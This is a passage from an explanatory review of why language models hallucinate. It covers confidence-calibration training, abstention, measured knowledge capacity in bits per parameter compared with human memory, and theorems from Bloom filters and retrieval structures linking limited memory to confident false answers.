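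The researchers reported that this reward improved calibration with no loss of accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. But the reward does not teach a model to decline, since even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right earns slightly more than nothing. A model that followed it to the letter would give replies like this one, which Kalai and colleagues use as an example of unnatural language: "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

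*From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes CogAlign, a method that also trains a model's stated confidence but uses a more detailed target. Earlier methods often used the share of sampled answers that were right. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers Canberra four times. The other six answers might all be Sydney, or they might be six different cities, or the model might have declined six times. The share of right answers is 40% in each case. CogAlign's target, CogConf, also accounts for how varied the wrong answers are and how often the model declines, so it can differ between these cases.

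The researchers tested the method on six sets of factual questions, some of them unlike the training questions. The models' stated confidence became more reliable, including on new tasks, and they answered questions as well as before. However, CogConf requires the right answers, which are available only in training. For a new question, the model has to estimate its confidence from what it can detect itself.

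Other parts of post-training can work against these methods. *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model's language more overconfident. A developer who rewards a model for honest doubt at one stage and for replies that people like at another may lose some of the benefit.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Fine-tuning can also make hallucination worse. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model on questions, some with answers it already knew and some with answers that were new to it. It learned the new answers more slowly. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, hallucination may fall at first but rises later.

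A likely explanation is that the examples teach the model both the new facts and a habit of answering confidently when no stored fact supports the answer, and that this habit can spread to other questions. If so, fine-tuning a model on thousands of obscure birthdays may teach it those birthdays but also make it invent other people's birthdays more often. Stopping the training before the model has learned most of the new facts limits the increase in made-up answers.

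### What does abstention training change?

Abstention training could give a model a new signal that it lacks a fact, connect an existing signal to its replies, or only teach it to sound cautious. A new signal seems unlikely to explain most of the gains, because a few thousand training questions cannot show a model which of millions of other facts it has stored. If it learns to decline the right questions outside the training set, something in its activations or in the questions must already have distinguished them from the ones it can answer. This fits the finding that features found in base models, which had never learned to decline, affected refusals in chat models.

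After training by Cheang and colleagues, Llama declined far more of the questions on which it would have guessed blindly than of those it had previously answered correctly. This suggests that it learned more than a cautious style, which would have made it decline both kinds equally often. The training worked poorly only for errors that drew on a real association, which were hard to detect from the model's activations. Part of what training changes can still be style, since models trained to reason on another model's worked solutions sounded more hesitant even though their internal confidence had not fallen.

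A model that declines only some questions might also be following a rough rule, such as declining whenever a name is rare. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare its responses to questions about equally obscure facts, some of which it knows and some of which it doesn't.

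## How much can a model store, and how does that compare with a person?

Training can change how often a model declines to answer, but the right rate depends on how much the model has stored. Researchers measure storage in bits rather than by counting facts, because a passport number contains far more information than the winner of a football match.

Identifying one of D equally likely options takes log₂ D bits, so it takes one bit for two options and two bits for four. Adam Kalai's birthday, without the year, is one of 365 dates, so it takes about 8.5 bits to store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used full birth dates with 12 possible months, 28 days and 200 years, which makes 67,200 possible dates, or about 16 bits for each person.

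A model can also store part of a date. If it gives the right date a probability of p, then:

bits stored = log₂ D + log₂ p

| What the model has learned | Probability of the right date | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 67,200 | 0 |
| The year | 1 in 336 | 7.6 |
| The day and month | 1 in 200 | 8.4 |
| The whole date, with some doubt | 1 in 2 | 15.0 |
| The whole date, with certainty | 1 | 16.0 |

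A confident error counts against the model, because the result is negative when the model gives the right date a lower probability than a random guess would.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random name, birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. Apart from the name, each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information. No pattern connects the details, so a model can get them right only by memorising. The researchers wrote the details into English sentences, varying the wording and order, and trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on these biographies alone.

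They scored the model only on tokens that carry information about a person, since predicting "was born on" requires no knowledge of anyone. They used the scores to calculate the minimum number of bits the model must be storing, then divided that by its number of parameters.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. Models that needed 1.8 bits per parameter or less to hold all the biographies learned nearly everything in them.

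The design of the model made little difference to how much it could store. Even models with no feed-forward blocks stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention can store facts too, which the account of feed-forward blocks as a model's memory leaves out. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, capacity depended mostly on the total number of parameters. One such model used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but an ordinary model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much.

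At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for about 870 million birth dates, without the names they belong to. Allen-Zhu and Li believe it is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate contain 20.5 billion words. This comparison is much less certain than their measurements, because it requires the average word to add less than 0.7 bits of knowledge. The 14 billion figure is also an extrapolation from models with less than a tenth as many parameters.

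A fact can take up space in a model's parameters without being available to a user, so the researchers tested whether the models could retrieve what they had stored. They trained the models further on questions about half the people, then asked about the other half. The models could answer most of the questions, though accuracy was about 1.2 times lower in those that were just full. The varied wording was essential. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li had found that models trained on a single fixed biography of each person memorised the text but could answer almost no questions about it.

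### Facts that appear rarely

Most facts appear fewer than 1,000 times in a model's training text. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Capacity depends on how many times the text states a fact, in any wording, rather than on the number of passes through the text. One pass through a large collection of web pages might include a million statements of the US capital and only one of an obscure person's birthday.

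Other training text also takes up space in the model. In a further experiment, only an eighth of the training text consisted of biographies that the researchers wanted the model to learn. The rest described 100 million other invented people, so many that most of them hardly appeared at all. The table compares the model's capacity for the useful facts with its capacity when each fact appeared 100 times and there was no such junk.

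| Appearances of each useful fact | Capacity, with junk in the training text |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |

Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm. The damage was also much smaller when a special marker preceded every useful biography, as a website's name might precede its articles. With the marker, capacity at 100 appearances fell by a factor of 2 rather than 20. The models had learned to prioritise memorising the marked text without any instruction to do so.

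### Why other experiments give 3.6 bits and 0.8 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information of any kind a model can memorise. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token at random from 2,048 options, so a token contains 11 bits and a string contains 704.

A model assigns high probabilities to the tokens of a string it has memorised, and a compression program can use those probabilities to write the string in fewer bits. The number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorised. Morris and colleagues added strings until the total saving stopped rising, which happened at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so models use little of the extra precision to memorise strings.

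Morris and colleagues' figure probably differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's for two reasons. First, Morris and colleagues counted every token, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li did not count the English sentences their models had to learn along with the biographical facts. Second, the models processed the random strings far more often. About 36,000 strings are enough to fill a model with 6.9 million parameters, which would process each string more than 50,000 times during training, compared with 1,000 times for each fact in the biographies.

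In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (May 2026), Song and Ye reported only 0.785 bits per parameter, using a method adapted from Morris and colleagues. Their models had just 5,600 to 20,700 parameters, approximately, and learned to attach a random label to each random sequence of four tokens. Only the labels counted as stored information, although the models also had to tell the sequences apart. The training included two techniques that discourage memorisation: strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. These settings probably explain much of the gap.

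| Experiment | What counted as stored | Largest model tested | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | Facts in English biographies | 500 million parameters | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | Facts in English biographies | 500 million parameters | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Every token of random strings | 20 million parameters | 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels only | 20,700 parameters | 0.8 |

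The figure of 2 bits per parameter is the most relevant to questions about facts, but it describes what a model can store under good conditions. A commercial model also has to learn grammar, reasoning and programming from the same text. When Morris and colleagues switched from random strings to web pages, the models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. When given more text, the models memorised less of each passage and learned more of the text's general patterns.

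Commercial models are trained on far more text than they can store. Meta trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold only about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text, so it must leave out most of the details.

### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

If every parameter stores roughly the same amount, larger models should know more obscure facts. Bojie Li used this idea in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026) to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. Li wrote 1,400 questions with the help of AI agents and sorted them into seven levels of obscurity, according to which of six increasingly large models could answer them. Many were about when an institution was founded or what a particular computer scientist worked on.

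The paper has since been substantially revised. It now covers 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and their scores lie close to a line that rises about 16 percentage points in accuracy with each tenfold increase in size. Li tested the line by leaving out one model at a time and estimating its size from a line fitted to the others. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true size, and 86% were within a factor of 3. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than the number in use at any one time, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment would suggest.

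Newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size. After adjusting for size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month between September 2023 and June 2026, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Small models improved greatly at reasoning over the same period. Developers have apparently found ways to fit more skill, but not more obscure facts, into a given number of parameters.

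The estimates for commercial models are much weaker. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, identified two problems. Li deducted points for wrong answers but did not let the score at any level fall below zero, which inflated small models' scores because they guess more. About 9% of the questions, mostly hard ones, were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, often because several researchers shared a name.

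Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, a figure the critics do not trust either. Li replied that agents had produced the paper in about four days and that the method could not reliably measure closed models. The revised paper gives a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion for GPT-5.5 and warns that the method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer, because a refusal earns no points. The critics did confirm that models of a given size had not improved over time.

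### Which facts are left out

Li's questions also show which kinds of facts models lack. The table groups the subjects by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them and gives the average share of models that answered correctly for each group.

| Wikipedia editions covering the subject | Questions about names | Questions about founding or opening years |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
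| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Fame helps models learn names more than dates. Anyone who writes about a famous bridge gives its name, but few mention the year it opened. Li concludes that a model needs enough mentions of each fact to learn it, however well known the subject is. This fits the experiments on invented biographies, and it explains how a model can recognise a name but lack the fact it needs to answer a question. The missing years often led to errors, with models giving wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about years but to fewer than 1% of those about capitals.

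Citation measures explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised a computer scientist. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who has about 3,000 citations and created FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models. Only 18% of models recognised Dan Suciu, who has 24,000 citations. The creator of a widely used tool appears by name in tutorials, blog posts and documentation, whereas a paper's author may appear only in reference lists.

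Models were also more likely to recognise researchers with distinctive names. After Li controlled for citations, models recognised 45% of researchers with unusual names but only 23% of those with common East Asian names. These are correlations, and some of the citation counts belonged to someone else with the same name. Still, the results suggest that what a model doesn't know depends on what people tend to write about on the web. Different models learn from much the same web pages, which helps to explain why Aijaz and colleagues found so much overlap in what models do not know.

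### How much people remember

Nobody can read probabilities from a person's memory, so psychologists estimate how much it holds from tests. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, made the best-known estimate in 1986. He treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future, and compared what went in with what came out.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes Landauer's method for estimating how quickly people store information in memory. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or heard words, music or nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes to days later. The tests were often multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would count. In many of the experiments, a second group took the test without studying the material, which showed how many answers people could guess.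 Landauer converted the difference between the groups' scores into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would take in about 3 billion bits in 70 years. Merkle puts the lifetime total at somewhat over a billion bits and considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten.

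The estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and a test can detect only the memories it covers. It also extends results from a few days to a whole lifetime, although people go on forgetting. After *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) responded to the estimate in *Cognitive Science*, Landauer (1988) published *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. As that title indicates, a billion bits is an estimate of what people retain. They might be able to hold far more.

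A 2008 experiment shows how much detail people can retain. In *Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues showed people pictures of 2,500 objects over five and a half hours, then showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one in each pair they had seen before.

| The other picture in the pair | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A different kind of object | 92% |
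| Another object of the same kind | 88% |
| The same object in a different state or pose | 87% |

This result is compatible with Landauer's, although it sounds like a far larger memory. Someone who picks the correct picture from a pair 88% of the time has shown about 0.47 bits of memory for each pair, or about 1,200 bits for 2,500 pictures. People saw each picture for three seconds, so at 2 bits per second they would have stored about 15,000 bits. The test measures only part of what they remember, because each pair checks only one distinction. According to The Psychologist, the researchers said they had raised "only the lower bound of what is possible".

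Recognising a picture is also easier than recalling it. A person who picks the right picture from nearly every pair could not list all 2,500 objects, whereas the models in the biography experiments had to produce each birth date.

### What the brain's hardware could hold

Another approach starts from synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which grow stronger or weaker as an animal learns. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscope images to reconstruct a small piece of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. In a few places, the same nerve fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another cell. The two synapses in each pair had been through the same activity and were almost the same size.

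A synapse's size is closely related to its strength, so this similarity suggests that the brain sets the strength quite precisely. The researchers calculated that about 26 distinguishable sizes would fit into the range they observed, which corresponds to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits per synapse.

Merkle cites estimates of 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses in a human brain. At 4.7 bits each, they could hold 47 trillion to 4,700 trillion bits, which is tens of thousands to millions of times Landauer's figure.

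This figure is not a reliable estimate of a person's memory for facts. The measurements come from a few pairs of synapses in one region of a rat's brain, and other regions may differ. Many synapses control movement, process what we see or keep the body running. Merkle also points out that the brain is highly redundant, so the number of synapses does not show how many of them add to its memory. If several synapses hold the same information, counting the bits in each would overstate the total.

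### Which store is larger?

The answer depends on whether we compare what a person and a model can retrieve or what their hardware could hold. Landauer's figure measures retrieval, so it should be compared with the 2 bits per parameter that a model can learn and give back. The synapse figure is about hardware capacity, and the equivalent for a model is the number of bits used to store each parameter, commonly 16.

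| | Retrievable information | What the hardware could hold |
|---|---|---|
| A person | About 1 billion bits | 47 trillion to 4,700 trillion bits |
| A model with 7 billion parameters | 14 billion bits | 112 billion bits |
| Which is larger | The model, 14 times | The person, 420 to 42,000 times |

Measured by retrievable information, even a model small enough to run on a laptop can store more than a person remembers. Measured by hardware capacity, a person's brain can hold hundreds or thousands of times more than that model, and a model with a trillion parameters would reach only a third of the lowest estimate for the brain. Comparing a person's retrievable memories with a model's hardware, or the reverse, would exaggerate the difference.

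The first comparison is more relevant to factual questions, but it still favours the model, because the 14 billion bits are what a model could retrieve after ideal training, while Landauer's billion is what people retain from ordinary life. If each fact appeared 100 times among the kind of junk that Allen-Zhu and Li tested, the same model would hold only about 350 million bits of useful facts, less than Landauer's estimate for a person. People also remember faces, voices and places, which a text model doesn't have to store.

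### Learning and forgetting

People need far fewer exposures than models do. In the picture experiment, people who saw each object for three seconds later recognised most of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, though a model with plenty of free space can learn faster. Song and Ye's small models needed about 37 passes through the data to learn random labels that took up a tenth of their capacity, and about 3,100 to learn labels that took up half of it.

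At 2 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person would need about 330 years to take in 14 billion bits. A model learns inefficiently, but it can reach that total in weeks or months because its developers can train it on an enormous amount of text, using thousands of chips at once.

People also forget. The AFT (2015), an American teachers' union, reported that students tested on recall had lost about 28% of what they had learned. The average loss was 16% across 52 experiments in which students only had to recognise the right answer. Losses vary widely around these averages because people forget more as time passes.

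A model's parameters do not change while people use it, so it does not lose facts over time, but it can lose them when developers alter it. Li cites research from 2025 in which models retained fewer facts after successive stages of fine-tuning. Developers also often store parameters with less precision to make a model cheaper to run, and this can remove facts too. Allen-Zhu and Li found that going from 16 bits to 8 did not noticeably reduce capacity, but going to 4 bits reduced it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

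Because its parameters are fixed, a model also does not learn from its conversations as a person does. It can use a new fact that appears in the prompt, but it loses that fact when the conversation ends. To make the fact last, developers have to train the model again, which risks making it hallucinate more. Without further training, a model will not retain the opening date of a new bridge, even if thousands of users mention it.

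## Does limited storage force a model into confident errors?

A model that has stored a million birthdays must still detect requests for birthdays it has not stored. This also takes memory, because the parameters must record which birthdays they hold. If that record is too rough, the model may give an invented date as if it were a stored one. Computer scientists faced the same problem in databases long before language models existed and worked out how many bits such a record needs.

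### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter, which Burton Howard Bloom devised in 1970, is a compact record of which items belong to a set. Google's Chrome browser once used one to check web addresses against a list of malicious sites.

The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an address, a program runs it through several hash functions and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. Each hash function is a formula that turns any text into an arbitrary-looking position in the row. To check an address, the program calculates its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the address is certainly not on the list. If they are all 1, it is probably on the list, but other addresses may have set the same bits by chance.

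The filter therefore never misses a listed address, but it also matches some unlisted ones. This did little harm in Chrome, because the browser ran a full check on any match before warning the user.

The false-positive rate, ε, is the share of unlisted items that a filter accepts. *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership* (Dietzfelbinger and Pagh, 2008) recounts a 1978 proof by Carter and colleagues that any filter needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per listed item when the possible items vastly outnumber the listed ones. A Bloom filter needs about 44% more than this minimum.

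A counting argument gives the minimum number of bits. Suppose a filter accepts a quarter of all possible addresses. A random list of n addresses falls entirely within that quarter with probability (1/4)ⁿ, so each setting of the bits can cover only one in 4ⁿ possible lists. The filter therefore needs at least 4ⁿ settings to cover every list, which takes 2n bits, or 2 bits per address.

| Bits per listed item | Lowest possible false-positive rate |
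|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% |

### Storing answers without a list of questions

A Bloom filter records only whether an item is in the set, whereas a retrieval structure stores a value for each item but keeps no list of the items. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh give the example of a program that has to tell girls' names from boys' names in a fixed collection. Their structure needs barely more than one bit per name because it does not store the names. It may return either answer for a name outside the collection.

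To look up a name, a retrieval structure uses hash functions to pick several entries in a table and combines their bits. Building the table means solving a set of equations so that the result is correct for every name in the collection. For any other name, the structure still returns a value, but an arbitrary one. A retrieval structure for birthdays would need about 8.5 bits per person and would return a date for Adam Kalai even if he were not in the collection.

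DeepSeek-V3 did not behave quite like this. A retrieval structure gives the same wrong date every time, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave three different ones.

Dietzfelbinger and Pagh also show how the table can recognise which names it contains, which takes storage beyond what the values need. The table stores s extra bits with each value as a short fingerprint of the name. When someone looks up a name, the program calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the stored bits. A name outside the collection passes this check with probability 2⁻ˢ. With 2 extra bits per person, the table would return a birthday for 25% of unknown names, and with 10 extra bits, for about 0.1%.

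### A theorem about confidence scores

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, extend this reasoning to models that express confidence. They imagine a huge collection of plausible statements, of which n, chosen at random, are true and the rest count as false. The model sees every true statement in training. It then reads statements one at a time and scores each from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true.

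In their theorem, a model's memory is the number of bits of information that its parameters contain about which statements are true. This can be far less than the total size of the parameters. They write μK for the distribution of scores on true statements and μN for the distribution on false ones. When true statements make up a tiny share of the collection, the model needs at least this much memory, apart from terms that become negligible as n grows:

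memory ≥ n · KL(μK ‖ μN)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(μK ‖ μN) = ∑ μK(x) log₂(μK(x) / μN(x))

The sum runs over the possible scores x. Suppose every true statement scores 0.8, a quarter of the false ones also score 0.8, and the rest score 0. The sum then has a single term, log₂(1/0.25), so the model needs 2 bits per fact, the same as the best filter with a false-positive rate of 25%. If no false statement scored 0.8, the formula would give infinitely many bits per fact. That result holds only for an endless supply of false statements, but even in a finite collection, separating true from false statements perfectly can take dozens of bits per fact.

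Guo and Li then ask which scores minimise the logarithmic loss, the kind of penalty used in pre-training, when memory is limited. The loss is −ln x for a true statement with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. They prove that the only optimal arrangement gives the same high score to every true statement and a fraction of the false ones, and 0 to all the other false statements. With m bits of memory per fact, that fraction is 2⁻ᵐ, or 25% at 2 bits and about 0.1% at 10.

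Giving doubtful statements a middling score does not minimise the model's loss. If only false statements scored 0.4, the model could lower them all to 0 and reduce its loss without using more memory. Any score above 0 must therefore also belong to some true statements, and the loss is lowest when all the true statements share one score.

If training gives true and false statements equal weight, the formulas give a shared score of 80% for a model with 2 bits per fact. Given 100 true and 100 false statements, the model would give this score to all 100 true statements and 25 of the false ones. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated on this mixture, because 100 of the 125 statements it rates at 80% are true. With 10 bits per fact, the model would rate fewer false statements as highly as the true ones, but the shared score would rise to 99.9%, so it would be more confident in the errors that remain.

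### Why a threshold does not help

In the best arrangement, having the model decline whenever its score is below some threshold cannot remove the errors alone. At any threshold up to 80%, the model accepts the 25 false statements along with the 100 true ones, and at any higher threshold it rejects them all.

Guo and Li also prove a more general limit on yes-or-no decisions, which does not assume that the model uses its memory perfectly. The limit holds however the model reaches a decision, even after several rounds of checking. The same argument covers repeated sampling and longer reasoning, because both draw on the same parameters. A probe adds a few parameters of its own but otherwise relies on the model's. These methods can recover information that a reply leaves out, but not information that the model never stored.

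A model can make fewer false claims, however, if it also rejects some facts. If it accepts a share a of the true statements, a formula from Xu and colleagues, converted to bits, gives this limit:

false-positive rate ≥ 2^(−(m + H(a))/a)

Here H(a) is −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a), the entropy of a choice with probabilities a and 1 − a.

| True statements accepted | Lowest false-positive rate, 2 bits per fact | Lowest false-positive rate, 10 bits per fact |
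|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 15% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.00002% |

With only 2 bits per fact, a model that forgot half its facts could reduce its false-positive rate from 25% to 1.6%. Limited memory therefore forces a trade-off between forgetting facts and accepting falsehoods, but it does not determine which error the model makes. Logarithmic loss favours accepting falsehoods, because its penalty grows without limit as the score given to a true statement approaches 0. A developer who prefers forgetting needs to train the model with a different penalty, because the original training may give some false statements the same scores as true ones, and a threshold added afterwards could not separate them.

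### Tests on random strings and book numbers

To test the theorem, Guo and Li trained small networks in the style of language models, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. At each training step, a network saw all these strings, labelled true, and as many new random strings, labelled false.

The networks gave some false strings the same high scores as true ones, as the theorem predicts. The difference between the two sets of scores corresponded to about 12% more information per string than the theoretical minimum for the same losses. The networks stored close to 2 bits per parameter, consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements. When the researchers gave more weight to recognising true strings, the networks accepted many more false ones. When they gave recognition little weight, both sets of scores spread out instead of gathering at one value,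 which the theorem does not predict.

The fit was also worse when true strings were common. In a further test, the excess over the minimum rose from 12–20% when true strings made up 0.3% of all possible strings to 40–45% when they made up 30%. The theorem covers only the case where facts are rare.

The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pre-trained language model with 2 billion parameters. The researchers froze these parameters and used a technique called LoRA to train a small add-on with 104,448 or 208,896 parameters. In some runs the model had to recognise 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, and in others 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The researchers gave the false ISBNs real opening digits and a valid final check digit to make them hard to spot.

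All 12 runs came within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum. Pre-training helped the model learn faster but did not noticeably change the final trade-off, and ISBNs gave much the same results as random numbers. The add-ons stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, about a tenth of what the small networks did. One run stored 3.4 bits per ISBN. At that level, even a perfect method would give about 9% of false ISBNs the same score as real ones.

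These experiments support the theorem under the conditions it assumes, but ordinary training doesn't match those conditions. The researchers deliberately made memory scarce and showed the models falsehoods labelled as false, which pre-training doesn't do. The models also judged complete statements rather than answering questions.

### Patternless facts in a closed world

The theorem applies only to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays and phone numbers, which a model cannot check against the rest of its knowledge. A model can reject many false statements about geography or chemistry without storing each fact separately, because those statements conflict with other things it has learned.

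The closed-world assumption favours the model, which has seen every true statement and can safely reject anything it doesn't recognise. In Kalai and Vempala's argument, by contrast, errors come from facts that are missing or rare in the training text, and a real model faces that problem as well as limited storage.

The theorem also averages over all plausible falsehoods, whereas users tend to ask about real people and things. The share of false statements a model accepts is therefore a different quantity from its hallucination rate on a test such as AA-Omniscience, and nobody can calculate from that rate how many bits the model uses for recognition.

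### Would a few more bits be enough?

With ten bits per fact, a model can have an error rate of 0.1% on a single statement, but a question about a birthday has 365 possible answers. If the model has not stored someone's birthday and accepts each date with a probability of 0.1%, there is a 30% chance that it will accept at least one. To reduce that chance to about 0.1%, it needs 18.5 bits per birthday. The retrieval structure needs the same total, with 8.5 bits for the date and 10 for recognition.

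At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 1.6 billion birthdays at 8.5 bits each. If it also had to recognise which birthdays it knows, each would take 18.5 bits, and it could store about 760 million. A large model should still have room to recognise nearly all the obscure facts it stores.

Recognising names takes less memory than recognising individual facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people each had five details containing 47.6 bits in total. Using 10 bits to recognise each person would add 21% to the memory needed, while using 10 bits for each detail would add 105%. A model short of memory would therefore save a lot by recording which names are familiar instead of which facts it has stored. This could help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku had a signal for Andrej Karpathy's name that stayed active when the model could not name one of his papers, though the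 arithmetic alone doesn't show that training produced the signal for this reason.

The theorem's result depends on how much memory training allocates to obscure facts. Guo and Li argue that this may be little, because common training techniques discourage memorisation and because learning patterns such as grammar reduces the loss on far more text than memorising any one birthday does. The benefit of recognition also shrinks quickly as memory per fact increases. In their formulas, with equal weight on true and false statements, the first bit per fact reduces the loss nearly 70 times as much as the tenth, so removing the last few errors improves the loss very little.

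Pan and colleagues trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters invented details about almost all of them. At 2 bits per parameter, the larger model would have had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile. It probably failed because it saw each of these people too few times, so a model can fail to learn facts even when it has enough parameters to store them.

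Other evidence suggests that capacity is not the main cause of hallucination in leading chatbots. Gemini 4 Carbon had a far lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience than Claude Fable 5.2, which more likely reflects how their developers trained them to decline to answer than a difference in capacity. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also scored better when the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, although their parameters had not changed. They had information about their own knowledge that they were not using, so they had not reached any limit set by memory.

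### Two later accounts of compression

Two papers from autumn 2026 also link hallucination to limited memory, but they differ in what the memory has to hold. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider N questions with K possible answers each. A model sees M of the questions with their answers, has B bits of memory and must answer all N. They prove that:

error rate ≥ (M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K)

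Here δ(r) is the lowest possible error rate on facts stored with r bits each. The first part of the formula covers facts in the training data that the model stored imperfectly, and the second covers guesses about facts that were not in the training data.

Suppose a model has 160 bits to store the answers to 5,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. One answer takes 3.3 bits, so the model can store 48 perfectly. If it sees 50 facts and spreads its memory evenly over them, it can get as few as 1.1% of them wrong. If it sees 2,000, it gets at least 78.7% of them wrong. But the lowest possible error rate over all 5,000 questions falls from 89.1% to 85.5%, so storing more facts less accurately can still be worthwhile.

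This calculation assumes the model has a list of the questions it has seen, but doesn't count the memory needed to store it. An exact list of 50 questions out of 5,000 would take about 400 bits, two and a half times the model's whole memory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and give a second formula that includes the memory needed for recognition, the subject of Guo and Li's theorem, but their main result leaves it out. With such a list, a model that was allowed to abstain could decline every question it had not seen. Wang and colleagues' main formula therefore explains why a model might recall a fact wrongly, but not why it would fail to notice that it had never learned one.

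They also taught language models made-up facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows Qwen3-8B's error rates on the facts it had been taught, for three sizes of LoRA adapter. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

| Facts taught | Small add-on | Medium add-on | Large add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
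| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

Larger add-ons retained more facts, as the theory predicts, but limited storage may not have caused the errors. Even the small add-on has roughly 3 million parameters, so storing all 28,672 digits would take only about 0.03 bits per parameter. Each fact appeared about 20 times in training, compared with 1,000 in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiment, and more training might have reduced the errors. The researchers did not measure confidence, so the results don't show whether the model could have recognised its mistakes.

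Xu and colleagues, in an October paper, do include the memory needed for recognition. Anxin Guo, the first author of the theorem on confidence scores, is also one of this paper's authors, so it extends that work rather than confirming it independently. The paper divides a model's limited memory among general rules, individual facts that no rule can supply, and a leftover record of which examples happened to be in the training data. For example, if a model has 100,000 bits for 10,000 individual facts, it has 10 bits for each, and it could accept every fact while accepting as few as 0.1% of false statements. If rules take up 80,000 of those bits, only 2 bits per fact remain, and a model that accepts every fact must also accept at least 25% of false statements.

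They tested this on small models that learned facts like those in a family tree, such as who someone's father is, and rules for combining them, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. They set the threshold low enough to accept every true fact, then counted how many false ones passed. Increasing the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 led the models to accept more false facts, and larger models were less affected. The researchers did not measure how many bits the models used to store rules or facts, so the result supports the theory only indirectly.

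Wang and colleagues found that the error rate on 8,192 questions fell from 45% to 9% when one stored digit determined the answers to ten questions. Their theory treats the rules that connect the answers as already known, so the rules take up no memory. In the October paper, the model has to store the rules, so a rule saves memory only if it takes up less space than the individual facts it replaces.

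### Looking facts up

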